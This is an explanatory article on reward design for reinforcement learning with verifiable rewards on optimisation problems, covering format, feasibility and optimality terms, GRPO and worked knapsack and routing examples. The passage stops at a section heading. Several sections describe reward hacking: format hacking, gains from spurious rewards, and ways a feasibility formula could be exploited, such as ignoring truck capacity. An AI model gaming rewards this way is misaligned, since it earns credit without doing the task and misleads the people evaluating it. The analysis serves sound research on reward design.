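# Format, feasibility and optimality terms in verifiable rewards for language models

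## Verifiable rewards and the three-part score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program assigns it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The method's best-known results are in mathematics and programming, where an answer is usually marked either right or wrong, depending on whether the final figure matches the known one or the code passes its tests.

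Many useful tasks, such as finding a short delivery route or writing fast code, have more than one acceptable answer. Some answers are far better than others, and often nobody knows the best one. For these tasks, researchers often build the reward from three terms. The format term depends on whether the grading program can read the answer, the feasibility term on whether the answer satisfies the problem's constraints, and the optimality term on how good the answer is.

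### The training loop

One round of RLVR starts with a prompt, the text of a problem. The model answers it several times, and the answers differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. Each complete answer is called a rollout. A program called the verifier extracts the solution from each rollout, checks it and returns a reward. An update then changes the model's parameters. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, defines the reward in its simplest form as 1 if the verifier judges the solution correct and 0 otherwise, sometimes with a format reward added.

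The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of language models. The usual practice until then was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's judgements of answers and then scores new ones. The Tulu team replaced the reward model with a checking function wherever the task allowed one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the model with 8 billion parameters and stayed at 93.5% for the one with 70 billion. When the team added the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, the results were noisier and worse on GSM8K.

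*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a two-part forerunner of the three-part score, the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model obtains high reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is harder when a program assigns the reward than when a learned judge does, but it is still possible. The *Tulu 3* team found that when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model's average score across a wider set of tests typically fell.

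### From reward to update

Formally, training tries to raise the expected reward, averaged over prompts $q$ and over the answers $o$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ gives to them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, write the gradient of this quantity as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

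For each rollout, the update finds the change in the parameters that would make that rollout more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the rollout's reward. Used directly, this update is noisy. If every reward is positive, each step raises the probability of whatever the model wrote, and only the size of the increase distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones. Practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward first.

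Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each rollout an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of four where one answer is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal.

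Because the advantage depends only on how a rollout compares with its peers, GRPO usually runs with many more samples per prompt than older methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64. In its basic form, the algorithm assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout. Training therefore makes a list with two good choices and one bad one more or less likely as a whole, and it takes many such comparisons for the model to learn which choice mattered. GRPO uses less memory than its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the prediction as its baseline. For language models, that network is typically about as large as the model itself.

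GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update. The rollouts come from the model before the update and become a poor guide once the model has changed a lot, so the algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, suggest clipping this ratio at 0.2 above or below 1, so that raising a token's probability by more than 20% in a good rollout, or lowering it by more than 20% in a bad one, brings no further gain. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the objective still counts the whole loss, so the update can correct the mistake.

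Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no clipping or other penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on one task. The networks were small and the tasks were robotics, so these figures do not carry over to language models, though the clipping rule is used there too. GRPO adds a penalty on the distance between the model and a fixed reference copy, which limits slow drift over many updates.

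Nothing in the advantage formula requires rewards of 0 and 1. Any number will do, and optimisation problems supply a finer scale.

### What an optimisation instance consists of

*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance $p$ as a triple $(X_p, f_p, C_p)$. The solution space $X_p$ is the set of all candidate solutions. The objective $f_p$ assigns each candidate a number to maximise or minimise. $C_p$ is the set of constraints, each a function that returns 1 if a candidate satisfies it and 0 if not. A candidate is feasible if every constraint returns 1, and the optimum is the best feasible candidate.

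A language model deals in text, so the definition needs two more pieces: a function $\phi$ that writes the instance out as a prompt, and a parser $\psi_p$ that turns the model's text back into a member of $X_p$. The model's solution is then

$$\hat{x}_p = \psi_p(\pi_\theta(\phi(p)))$$

The parser can be as simple as a search for a list in square brackets. Although it is formally defined to map every text to a candidate, real parsers fail on some texts, and a format term penalises those failures.

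The knapsack problem makes a convenient running example. Given items with weights and values, choose a set whose total weight stays within a capacity and whose total value is as large as possible. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-ENGINE*, a framework for training language models on hard optimisation problems, illustrate it with a capacity of 20 and four items:

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
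| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 |

Here $X_p$ contains the 16 subsets of the four items, $f_p$ adds up the values, and $C_p$ contains only the weight limit. The model replies with a list of item numbers such as [0, 2, 3]. The designer has some choice over which errors count as parsing failures and which count as constraint violations. If the solution space consists of subsets, the list [3, 3] lies outside it because it names one item twice. If the space consists of all lists of item numbers, [3, 3] is a legitimate candidate that violates a no-repeats constraint.

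### Cheap to check, hard to solve

Knapsack is NP-hard. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for one NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

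Lin and colleagues note that finding an optimal solution may be intractable, while checking whether a candidate is feasible and computing its objective value are typically efficient. This makes such problems attractive for training, because a program can check every rollout without human labels. For a knapsack answer, the verifier adds up the weights and values of the chosen items and compares the total weight with the capacity. For the travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is the shortest round trip through a set of cities, it confirms that the tour visits each city once and adds up the distances.

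Adding up the weights and values of the chosen items is a quick way to check feasibility and value, but it doesn't check optimality. In their published knapsack example, Li and colleagues give [0, 2, 3] as an optimal solution, with weight 18 and value 25. Both sums are correct, but items 1, 2 and 3 also fit within the capacity, with weight 19 and value 26, so the stated solution is not optimal. Finding this error requires looking at other subsets. Four items have only 16 subsets, of which 15 fit within the capacity, and the best value is 26. With 80 items there are about $10^{24}$ subsets.

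However, NP-hardness only describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size. When the weights are whole numbers, an exact method for knapsack fills in a table with about as many entries as the number of items times the capacity. The largest knapsacks in the team's own benchmark have up to about 80 items and a capacity of at most roughly 8,000, so the table has fewer than a million entries, which a laptop can fill in almost instantly. No comparable method is known for the travelling-salesman problem. So even among NP-hard problems, how good a reference value the designer can practically compute depends on the task.

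### Why right or wrong is too coarse

A right-or-wrong reward must set a threshold for quality. Suppose it gives 1 to any feasible answer. Items 1, 2 and 3 then score 1, and so does item 0 alone, which has a value of 4 and leaves 17 units of capacity unused. If every answer in a group is feasible, the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the model from the poor packing towards the good one. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a delivery route. There are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings of 20 cities, and a valid route three times longer than necessary is useless in practice.

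Suppose instead that only the optimum is rewarded. Items 0, 2 and 3, whose total value is one unit below the optimum, would then score 0, the same as a packing that exceeds the weight limit. On large instances few rollouts would reach the optimum, so most groups would contain only zeros. The designer would also need the true optimum for every training instance, which is impractical to compute for many problems. A lower threshold, such as 90% of the best known value, would reduce both problems but not eliminate them. A reward that rises with quality needs no threshold, and it can distinguish between two feasible answers in the same group even when neither is optimal.

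### The NP-ENGINE and Forge reward

The canonical three-part score comes from *NP-ENGINE*, which appeared in October 2025. The team published it in 2026 as *Forge*, with the same formula. The framework covers ten NP-hard tasks. Each has a generator that produces new instances, a verifier, and a heuristic solver, which quickly finds good but not necessarily optimal solutions. The heuristic solver supplies the reference value. For the travelling salesman problem, for example, the solver starts from several different cities, builds a tour from each by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited city, and then improves the tours with small local changes.

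The format term is

$$R_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the format is valid} \\ -1 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

A valid answer contains step-by-step reasoning followed by a clearly marked final answer. The optimality term compares the value of the model's solution, $M_s$, with the reference value, $M_h$:

$$R_{\text{optimal}} = \begin{cases} M_s / M_h & \text{for maximisation} \\ M_h / M_s & \text{for minimisation} \end{cases}$$

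The ratio is upside down for minimisation so that a higher number always means a better solution. The feasibility term then decides whether the model receives this ratio:

$$R_{\text{feasibility}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{optimal}} & \text{if the solution is feasible} \\ -1.5 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The total is $R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{feasibility}}$. The score has three parts, but the sum has only two terms because the feasibility term includes the optimality term. A feasible answer receives its ratio instead of the penalty, with no separate bonus for feasibility. Training with this reward on gradually harder instances raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of feasible answers from 29.6% to 93.1% on the team's benchmark. Its average quality, with infeasible answers counted as zero, reached only 46.6% of the reference.

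Five answers to the knapsack instance illustrate the formula. Their totals below are original calculations, not figures from either paper, and use the true optimum of 26 as the reference value.

| Answer | Items | Weight | Value | Format term | Feasibility term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 26 | +1 | 26/26 = 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 0, 2, 3 | 18 | 25 | +1 | 25/26 = 0.96 | 1.96 |
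| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4/26 = 0.15 | 1.15 |
| D | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 22 | 30 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.50 |
| E | unreadable | – | – | −1 | −1.5 (assumed) | −2.50 |

Answer D has the highest value in the table. If the verifier skipped the weight check, D would have a ratio of 30/26 and a total score of 2.15, more than the best feasible packing. Breaking a constraint often improves the objective, so the formula includes the ratio only for feasible answers.

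Going from D, an overfull knapsack, to C, a nearly empty one, raises the total by 1.65. Going from C to A raises it by 0.85, although A holds more than six times as much value as C, and the last step from B to A adds only 0.04. Under this formula, a model can gain most of its reward by giving readable and feasible answers, and it gains the least from optimising them.

Both papers state that the ratio lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if no answer beats the reference. If the reference were 25, which Li and colleagues took to be the optimum, answer A would have a ratio of 26/25 and a total score of 2.04.

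The total for E is based on the assumption that an unreadable answer takes both penalties. If the parser recovers no list from a text, the text contains no feasible solution, so a literal reading of the sum gives −2.5. An implementation that stops at the failed format check would return −1 instead, putting E half a point below D rather than two points below it.

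## The format term

The format term rewards the model for putting its solution where the parser looks. Answer E in the knapsack table was unreadable, but it could have contained the best packing. For example, if a model writes "take everything except the first item", it has correctly chosen items 1, 2 and 3, but a parser that looks for a list in square brackets finds nothing to score. Many designs also use the format term to make the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

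### What a format check does

A format check usually runs a few pattern matches on the finished text. For knapsack, it might look for one pair of tags around the reasoning, then another around the answer. Inside the answer, it would look for a bracketed list whose entries convert to whole numbers. The check fails if the model hits its length limit before closing the reasoning tags, gives the list only in the reasoning, or spells out the item numbers in words.

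Other projects have copied the prompt template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, one that has only learned to continue text. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a modified version. The prompt describes an assistant that first thinks through the problem and then gives the user the answer. The format term is 1 if the response follows that structure and 0 otherwise.

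Some tasks need more than one answer field. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a model on two small optimisation problems that required choosing rows from a table. They prompted it to end with two lines, one listing the chosen rows without spaces and one stating how many rows it chose. If parsing fails, the verifier treats the list as empty, so an unreadable answer gets an exact-match reward of 0, the same as a wrong one.

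A model that reasons in writing often mentions several candidate solutions, so the parser also needs a rule for choosing among them. Two of the public grading programs that Lyu (2026) examined in *Same Answer, New Box* read only the last \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around an answer. A looser rule misses fewer good answers but can accept rollouts that append several solutions.

### How much the layout is worth

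In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* weighted format and accuracy equally. *Logic-RL* applied rule-based rewards to generated logic puzzles a month later. Designs since then differ widely in how much reward they give for format.

Li and colleagues add or subtract 1 point in Forge, while Alam and Rastogi give a bonus of 0.1. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of ten base models, compared a penalty of −1 with no format term. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) has no format term, but its verifier checks only the text between the answer tags, so an answer anywhere else earns 0. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a paper on long factual answers, gives the whole rollout −1, whatever its content, if the structure is wrong or the answer fails any of three automated quality checks.

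| Design | Correct layout | Wrong layout | Rest of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* | 1 | 0 | right-or-wrong accuracy term on checkable tasks |
| Li and colleagues | +1 | −1 | quality ratio, or −1.5 if infeasible |
| Alam and Rastogi | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 for a correct answer |
| Zeng and colleagues, strict version | no bonus | −1 | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
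| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | no bonus | 0 | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Liu and Wang | no bonus | −1 | 0.4 per true claim, −0.6 per false claim |

The size of the format term determines whether a poor answer in the correct layout can score higher than a good answer with formatting errors. Under the Forge formula, a rollout that contains the best knapsack packing but lacks its reasoning tags scores −1 + 1 = 0 if the parser still recovers the list, while a packing of item 0 alone in the correct layout scores 1.15. With the 0.1 bonus, a correct answer without reasoning tags gets 0.9 and a wrong answer in perfect layout gets 0.1, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

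Even when correct format is a precondition, a malformed answer can score higher than a well-formed one. In Liu and Wang's scheme, a well-formed answer consisting of two false claims scores −1.2, while a malformed answer scores −1.

There is little direct evidence on which arrangement is best, because these projects differ in their models and tasks as well as their rewards. *Rubric as Reward* reports one comparison, on logic problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. Scoring answer correctness, the validity of the steps and format compliance as separately weighted criteria worked better than merging the same checks into one score. Accuracy reached 51.8% on 166 hard questions, 6.6 points above the baseline. The difference is only eleven questions, so the result needs a larger test.

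### Keeping the reasoning written out

A tag check can discourage a model from dropping its reasoning altogether, though it cannot distinguish good reasoning from padding. Alam and Rastogi saw a model drop its reasoning on the longest increasing subsequence problem. The task is to pick as many numbers as possible from a list, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is rows 3, 4 and 5, with a length of 3. The lists had 5 to 16 numbers, and each had exactly one longest increasing subsequence, so a program could check the chosen rows as well as the length.

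The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 120 updates with GRPO. When the reward depended only on the reported length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave terse final answers. One plausible reason is that a model can often guess the length, a small whole number, from the look of the list, so reasoning added little to the reward.

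An answer-only reward does not always have this effect. On the other problem, scheduling as many non-overlapping activities as possible, the same kind of reward improved the schedules themselves. Alam and Rastogi drew 256 answers per test instance and took the most common schedule, which was exactly right on about 34% of instances, up from 0.4% before training.

For the subsequence problem, they then added the format bonus:

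$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

Both terms are 0 or 1, and the format term requires a reasoning block and properly marked answer fields. With this reward, responses stayed close to their original length. The model still did poorly at finding the right rows, and both trained versions scored lower on this than the untrained model. Nearly every response now contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer. The bonus did not produce correct sequences, and it may not be the only cause of the longer responses, because the run with the bonus also had a higher length limit (7,680 tokens instead of 2,048).

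Rewarding only the exact sequence of rows worked much better. The most common sequence was then correct on about 42% of test instances, up from about 8%. This is encouraging for the three-part score, because a Forge-style verifier requires the full list of chosen items and would give no reward for a guessed total value.

Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list. The features explained 87% of the variation in answers after training with the bonus, but none of the variation in the untrained model's answers. They take this as a sign that training reinforces shortcuts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features include approximate solutions to the problem, which should also predict the answers of a model that solved it properly.

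### What a strict layout costs

A strict format requirement can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong. In one of the published scheduling examples, the best schedule consists of activities 5, 2 and 4, and the prompt asks for them in order of finishing time. A model that lists the same activities as 2, 4, 5 gets 0 from the exact-match reward. A verifier that checked for overlaps and counted the activities would accept both lists.

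Zeng and colleagues tested how strict format requirements affect training on mathematics problems. Their default reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The strict version gave −1 to any response that broke the required layout, such as putting the final answer in \boxed{}, so a correct answer outside the box earned less than a wrong answer inside it.

With the strict reward, the base model Llama-3.1-8B soon wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed the layout from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its reasoning became shorter. In the main runs, which had no format term, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for the Llama model and from 40.3% to 55.2% for the Qwen model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the format penalty limiting exploration,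 because many base models cannot follow the layout at first and the penalty discourages correct attempts before they have learned where to put the answer.

This experiment tested one large penalty on two base models, so it doesn't show that a 0.1 bonus would do similar harm. The starting model probably matters a lot. Li and colleagues chose an instruction-tuned model for Forge because it followed instructions better during training, and the model learned to give mostly feasible answers despite a format term of plus or minus 1.

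A model can keep to the required layout without a format term in its reward. With a suitable prompt, the base model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* already produced well-formed responses with high probability, and rewarding correct answers inside the tags quickly reinforced this behavior. The paper also reports that, in early experiments, more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking. Where layout failures are common, restricting the tokens that the model may write can prevent them without any reward.

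A model trained on several tasks with different answer formats can also end up using one format for all of them. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The instructions asked for "####" before the answer to a GSM8K problem and \boxed{} around the answer to a problem from MATH, a harder collection. In all three runs that used a learned reward model, Qwen3-8B ended up using \boxed{} for both. Its score on GSM8K fell from 32.0% to zero, while its score on MATH rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%.

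The zeros almost certainly reflect the missing "####" marker rather than a loss of arithmetic ability, because a run whose mathematics reward came from a hand-written rule reached 95.3% on GSM8K. Many of the answers behind the starting score of 32.0% may also have been unreadable. Feng and colleagues call this behaviour format hacking, though the reward models may simply have failed to detect the wrong marker. A verifier that required "####" would have given those answers no reward, and training would have pushed the model to keep the two layouts separate.

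### How much of the measured gain is formatting

If training teaches a model a layout and the benchmark's grader accepts only that layout, the model's score rises even when its answers stay the same. Some of the reported gains from RLVR arise this way, but the share varies greatly with the model, the prompt and the grader.

The best-known evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewarding any response that contained a \boxed{} expression raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. An earlier version of the results, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in an essay on flawed baselines, gave the format reward's gain as 16.4 points.

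Shao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random, which favours no layout, and accuracy rose by 21.4 points. Training this model evidently brings out something besides boxed answers, and a format-only reward may bring it out too. The gain from a format-only reward therefore doesn't establish that about half of the normal gain is formatting.

Researchers disagree about why training with spurious rewards improves performance. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify habits that the model learned in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead argues that such training makes the model retrieve memorised answers. Tests in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) support the idea that memorisation plays some part. Given only the first 80% of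 each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer 58% of the time. It got no answers right on the newer AIME 2025 competition, although AIME problems are also much harder.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and considers its own training data free of contamination. Even if the training questions were clean, the model may have memorised test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests more broadly that random updates make the model's existing capabilities more usable. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The review considers the cause an open question.

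Lyu measured the contribution of layout more directly by changing the grader rather than the models. Lyu had published models from before and after RLVR on mathematics answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects, then scored the same outputs twice, once with graders copied from public code and once with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

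On 500 science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 30.6 points after training when the grader accepted only boxed answers, but by 9.8 points when a more flexible extractor was used on the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the box-only grader and 4.0 with the flexible extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from formatting. The untrained models had mostly stated their answers in the text, and training moved many of those answers into the box. Formatting still accounted for 79% of the gain when the prompt asked for a box. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses in place of the extractor.

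The 82% depends heavily on the setting. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, the format share was only 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, box-only graders and the flexible extractor found nearly the same gain, because the model boxed almost all of its readable answers both before and after training. Layout therefore cannot explain much of the gain on mathematics in that setup. The result was different in a 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, cited by Lyu, where most of the gain that a strict grader measured on the training subject came from its scores catching up with a lenient grader's.

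Three of the four pairs in the 82% figure include models from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, whose training reward had no format term. Results can therefore reflect format learning even when the reward has no format term.

### Separating format from ability

A strict grader's accuracy is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{strict accuracy} = P(\text{readable}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

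Suppose 60% of a model's answers are readable before training and 95% afterwards, while 70% of the readable answers are correct both times. The reported accuracy rises from 42% to 66.5%. Publishing the two rates separately would help show where the gain came from, though not conclusively, because the answers that become readable may be to easier or harder questions than the rest.

Lyu gets around this by scoring the same outputs again. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain that the original grader reports and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain under one flexible extractor applied to both models, then

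$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

In the science example this is (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%. The calculation uses only the saved outputs, so it requires no further training. Its accuracy depends on how well the extractor detects answers. With another grader, which also accepted letters in the text, the gain on those questions was only 1.0 point, partly because that grader detected answers from the untrained model that the flexible extractor had missed. Lyu recommends naming the grader used for every reported number and stating how often it detects an answer in the untrained model's output.

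Tu and colleagues address the same problem by counting answers that the grader cannot extract and comparing accuracy only on questions that both models answered. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no extractable answer to 2,492 questions, compared with 63 for a reasoning-trained model of the same size. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4% and 17.1% respectively. Missing answers include refusals as well as formatting failures, so the gap in missing answers reflects willingness to answer as well as formatting. Tu and colleagues also recommend that RLVR projects either include an instruction or format component in the reward or test instruction-following separately.

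Optimisation benchmarks have the same problem. Forge gives no credit for invalid solutions, so a good packing that the parser misses scores the same as an overfull knapsack. Some of the rise in feasible answers after training could therefore come from the model learning to write solutions the parser can read. Running a more flexible parser over the model's saved answers from before training would show how many feasible solutions the original parser missed.

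## The feasibility term

After the parser extracts a solution, the verifier checks it against the problem's constraints, and the feasibility term converts the result into reward. Some designs score the whole check as pass or fail, while others reward each satisfied constraint separately. A designer can also leave the constraints out of the reward and enforce them with ordinary code.

### How a constraint checker works

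Jiang and colleagues give [0, 3, 5, 4, 1, 2, 6, 0] as a sample answer to a travelling-salesman problem with seven cities, numbered 0 to 6. A checker confirms that the route ends where it began, drops the closing 0, and confirms that each city appears exactly once in the remaining list. Mathematical formulations of the problem often add a constraint for every group of cities to rule out solutions made of several separate loops. The checker doesn't need these constraints because a single list cannot describe separate loops.

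An answer can pass one of these checks and fail the other. DeepSeek-R1's tour of 48 cities, which Jiang and colleagues print in full, returned to its starting city but passed through most of the others twice and never visited city 11.

The checker tests a capacity limit by adding up loads. A knapsack has one total to compare with the limit, but in vehicle routing, where several trucks serve customers from a depot, each truck has its own total. Suppose each truck can carry 10 units and four customers want 4, 5, 3 and 6. If one truck serves customers 1 and 2 and another serves customers 3 and 4, the loads are 9 and 9, both within the limit. Pairing customer 1 with 3 and customer 2 with 4 gives 7 and 11, so the second truck is overloaded although the combined load is the same. The checker also has to confirm that every customer appears exactly once across all the routes, because a model could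 otherwise meet the capacity limit by leaving a customer out.

An independent set is a set of points (vertices) in a network, no two of which are joined by a link (an edge). The aim is to find the largest such set. One of the published examples has ten vertices, numbered 0 to 9, and ten edges.

Four of the edges run from vertex 1 to vertices 2, 3, 6 and 9. Three more run from vertex 9 to 0, 5 and 6, two from vertex 4 to 3 and 5, and the last from vertex 2 to 6. Vertices 7 and 8 have no edges.

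The checker searches the edges for one with both ends in the answer. For the set [0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8] it finds none, so the answer is feasible and has size 6. Adding vertex 6 would make the set larger but infeasible, because 2 and 6 share an edge. The checker should also reject or merge repeated entries, because simply counting the entries would give [0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8] a size of 7.

### One verdict or credit for each constraint

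Li and colleagues give every infeasible answer a reward of −1.5, so a routing plan that puts one truck one unit over its limit scores the same as a list of random numbers. A group whose rollouts are all readable but infeasible therefore provides no training signal.

Jiang and colleagues give credit for each constraint instead. Their feasibility reward for an answer $\hat{x}$ is

$$R_f(\hat{x}) = \begin{cases} \omega_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i\, c_i(\hat{x}) & \text{if the answer is readable} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

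Here $c_i$ is the result, 1 or 0, of checking constraint $i$. The weight $\omega_0$ is a format term inside the feasibility term. They chose the other weights separately for each of their seven problems:

| Problem | Readable | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 0.2 | each city visited exactly once 0.5; returns to start 0.3 |
| Orienteering (collect the most prizes within a distance limit) | 0.2 | starts at depot 0.1; no place visited twice 0.2; within distance limit 0.5 |
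| Vehicle routing | 0.2 | starts at depot 0.1; each customer visited exactly once 0.1; within capacity 0.6 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.2 | all jobs scheduled 0.2; no machine conflicts 0.2; steps of each job in order 0.4 |
| Independent set, vertex cover, flow-shop scheduling | 0.2 | one constraint 0.8 |

The weights for each problem add up to 1. In orienteering, the distance limit has the largest weight because language models easily break it.

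Jiang and colleagues had seen this after supervised training, in which their model learned to copy 500,000 solver-made solutions per problem. Only 54% of its orienteering answers and 59% of its vehicle-routing answers were then feasible. They examined the infeasible answers to 300 orienteering, routing and independent-set instances and found that most violations were slight, such as routes that were a little too long or trucks that carried a little too much.

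They call this behaviour over-greedy and say the model breaks limits to get a better objective value. There may be a simpler explanation. Supervised training rewards the model for reproducing the solver's text, not for a high objective value. Good solutions to these problems tend to use nearly all of the available distance or capacity, so an imperfect copy will often end up just over the limit. Under either explanation, a reward that depends on the limit gives the model information that supervised training did not.

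The scheme gives credit for each type of constraint, not for each truck or edge, and ignores the size of a violation. A plan gets 0.4 whether it puts one truck one unit over capacity or overloads every truck. An independent set gets 0.2 whether it has one bad edge or fifty, so the scheme is all-or-nothing for the three problems with a single type of constraint.

### What an answer earns by breaking only the hardest constraint

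An answer that breaks only the constraint with the largest weight still receives 0.4 in vehicle routing, and 0.5 in orienteering and the travelling-salesman problem. DeepSeek-R1's tour, for example, would have received 0.2 for being readable and 0.3 for returning to its start. It matters much more whether such an answer also receives the optimality reward, and the paper is inconsistent on this.

For problems with a cost to minimise, the optimality reward is

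$$R_o(\hat{x}) = \frac{\alpha}{1 + M_o(\hat{x})}$$

where $M_o$ is the optimality gap, the relative distance between the answer's cost and the best known cost, and $\alpha$ is 1. This works out as the best known cost divided by the answer's cost. The formula withholds the reward only from unreadable answers. In a later discussion of what reinforcement learning contributed, however, Jiang and colleagues write that an infeasible solution has an optimality reward of zero. The appendix does not settle the matter. For orienteering and independent sets, where the aim is to maximise, it replaces the formula with a plain ratio and again attaches no feasibility condition.

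The difference is large for vehicle routing. The totals in this table are original calculations from the two formulas:

| Answer | Feasibility reward | Total if only unreadable answers lose the optimality reward | Total if infeasible answers lose it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known routes | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Feasible routes, 25% longer | 1.0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| One truck slightly overloaded, 2% shorter than the best | 0.4 | 1.42 | 0.40 |
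| One truck serves everybody, half the distance | 0.4 | 2.40 | 0.40 |

If only unreadable answers lost the optimality reward, a model would earn the most by ignoring truck capacity. Doing so could roughly halve the distance. On one of the paper's test sets with 50 locations, the average travelling-salesman tour had a length of 5.73 and the average set of truck routes 10.81. Independent sets would be even easier to exploit. The solutions found for the 50-vertex test graphs averaged about 21 vertices, so a model that listed all 50 would have a ratio of about 2.4 and a total reward of 2.6, compared with 2.0 for a perfect answer. The travelling-salesman "tour" [0, 0] has a length of zero, which makes the formula divide by zero.

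The code therefore probably withholds the optimality reward from infeasible answers. The share of feasible routing answers rose to 80% during training, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it. A model that starts close to good solutions mostly samples slight violations, and a slight violation loses 0.6 in feasibility reward while gaining a few hundredths in distance. Training could therefore have improved feasibility even if the code didn't withhold the reward, as long as the model never found the one-truck answer.

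### When partial credit helps and when it traps

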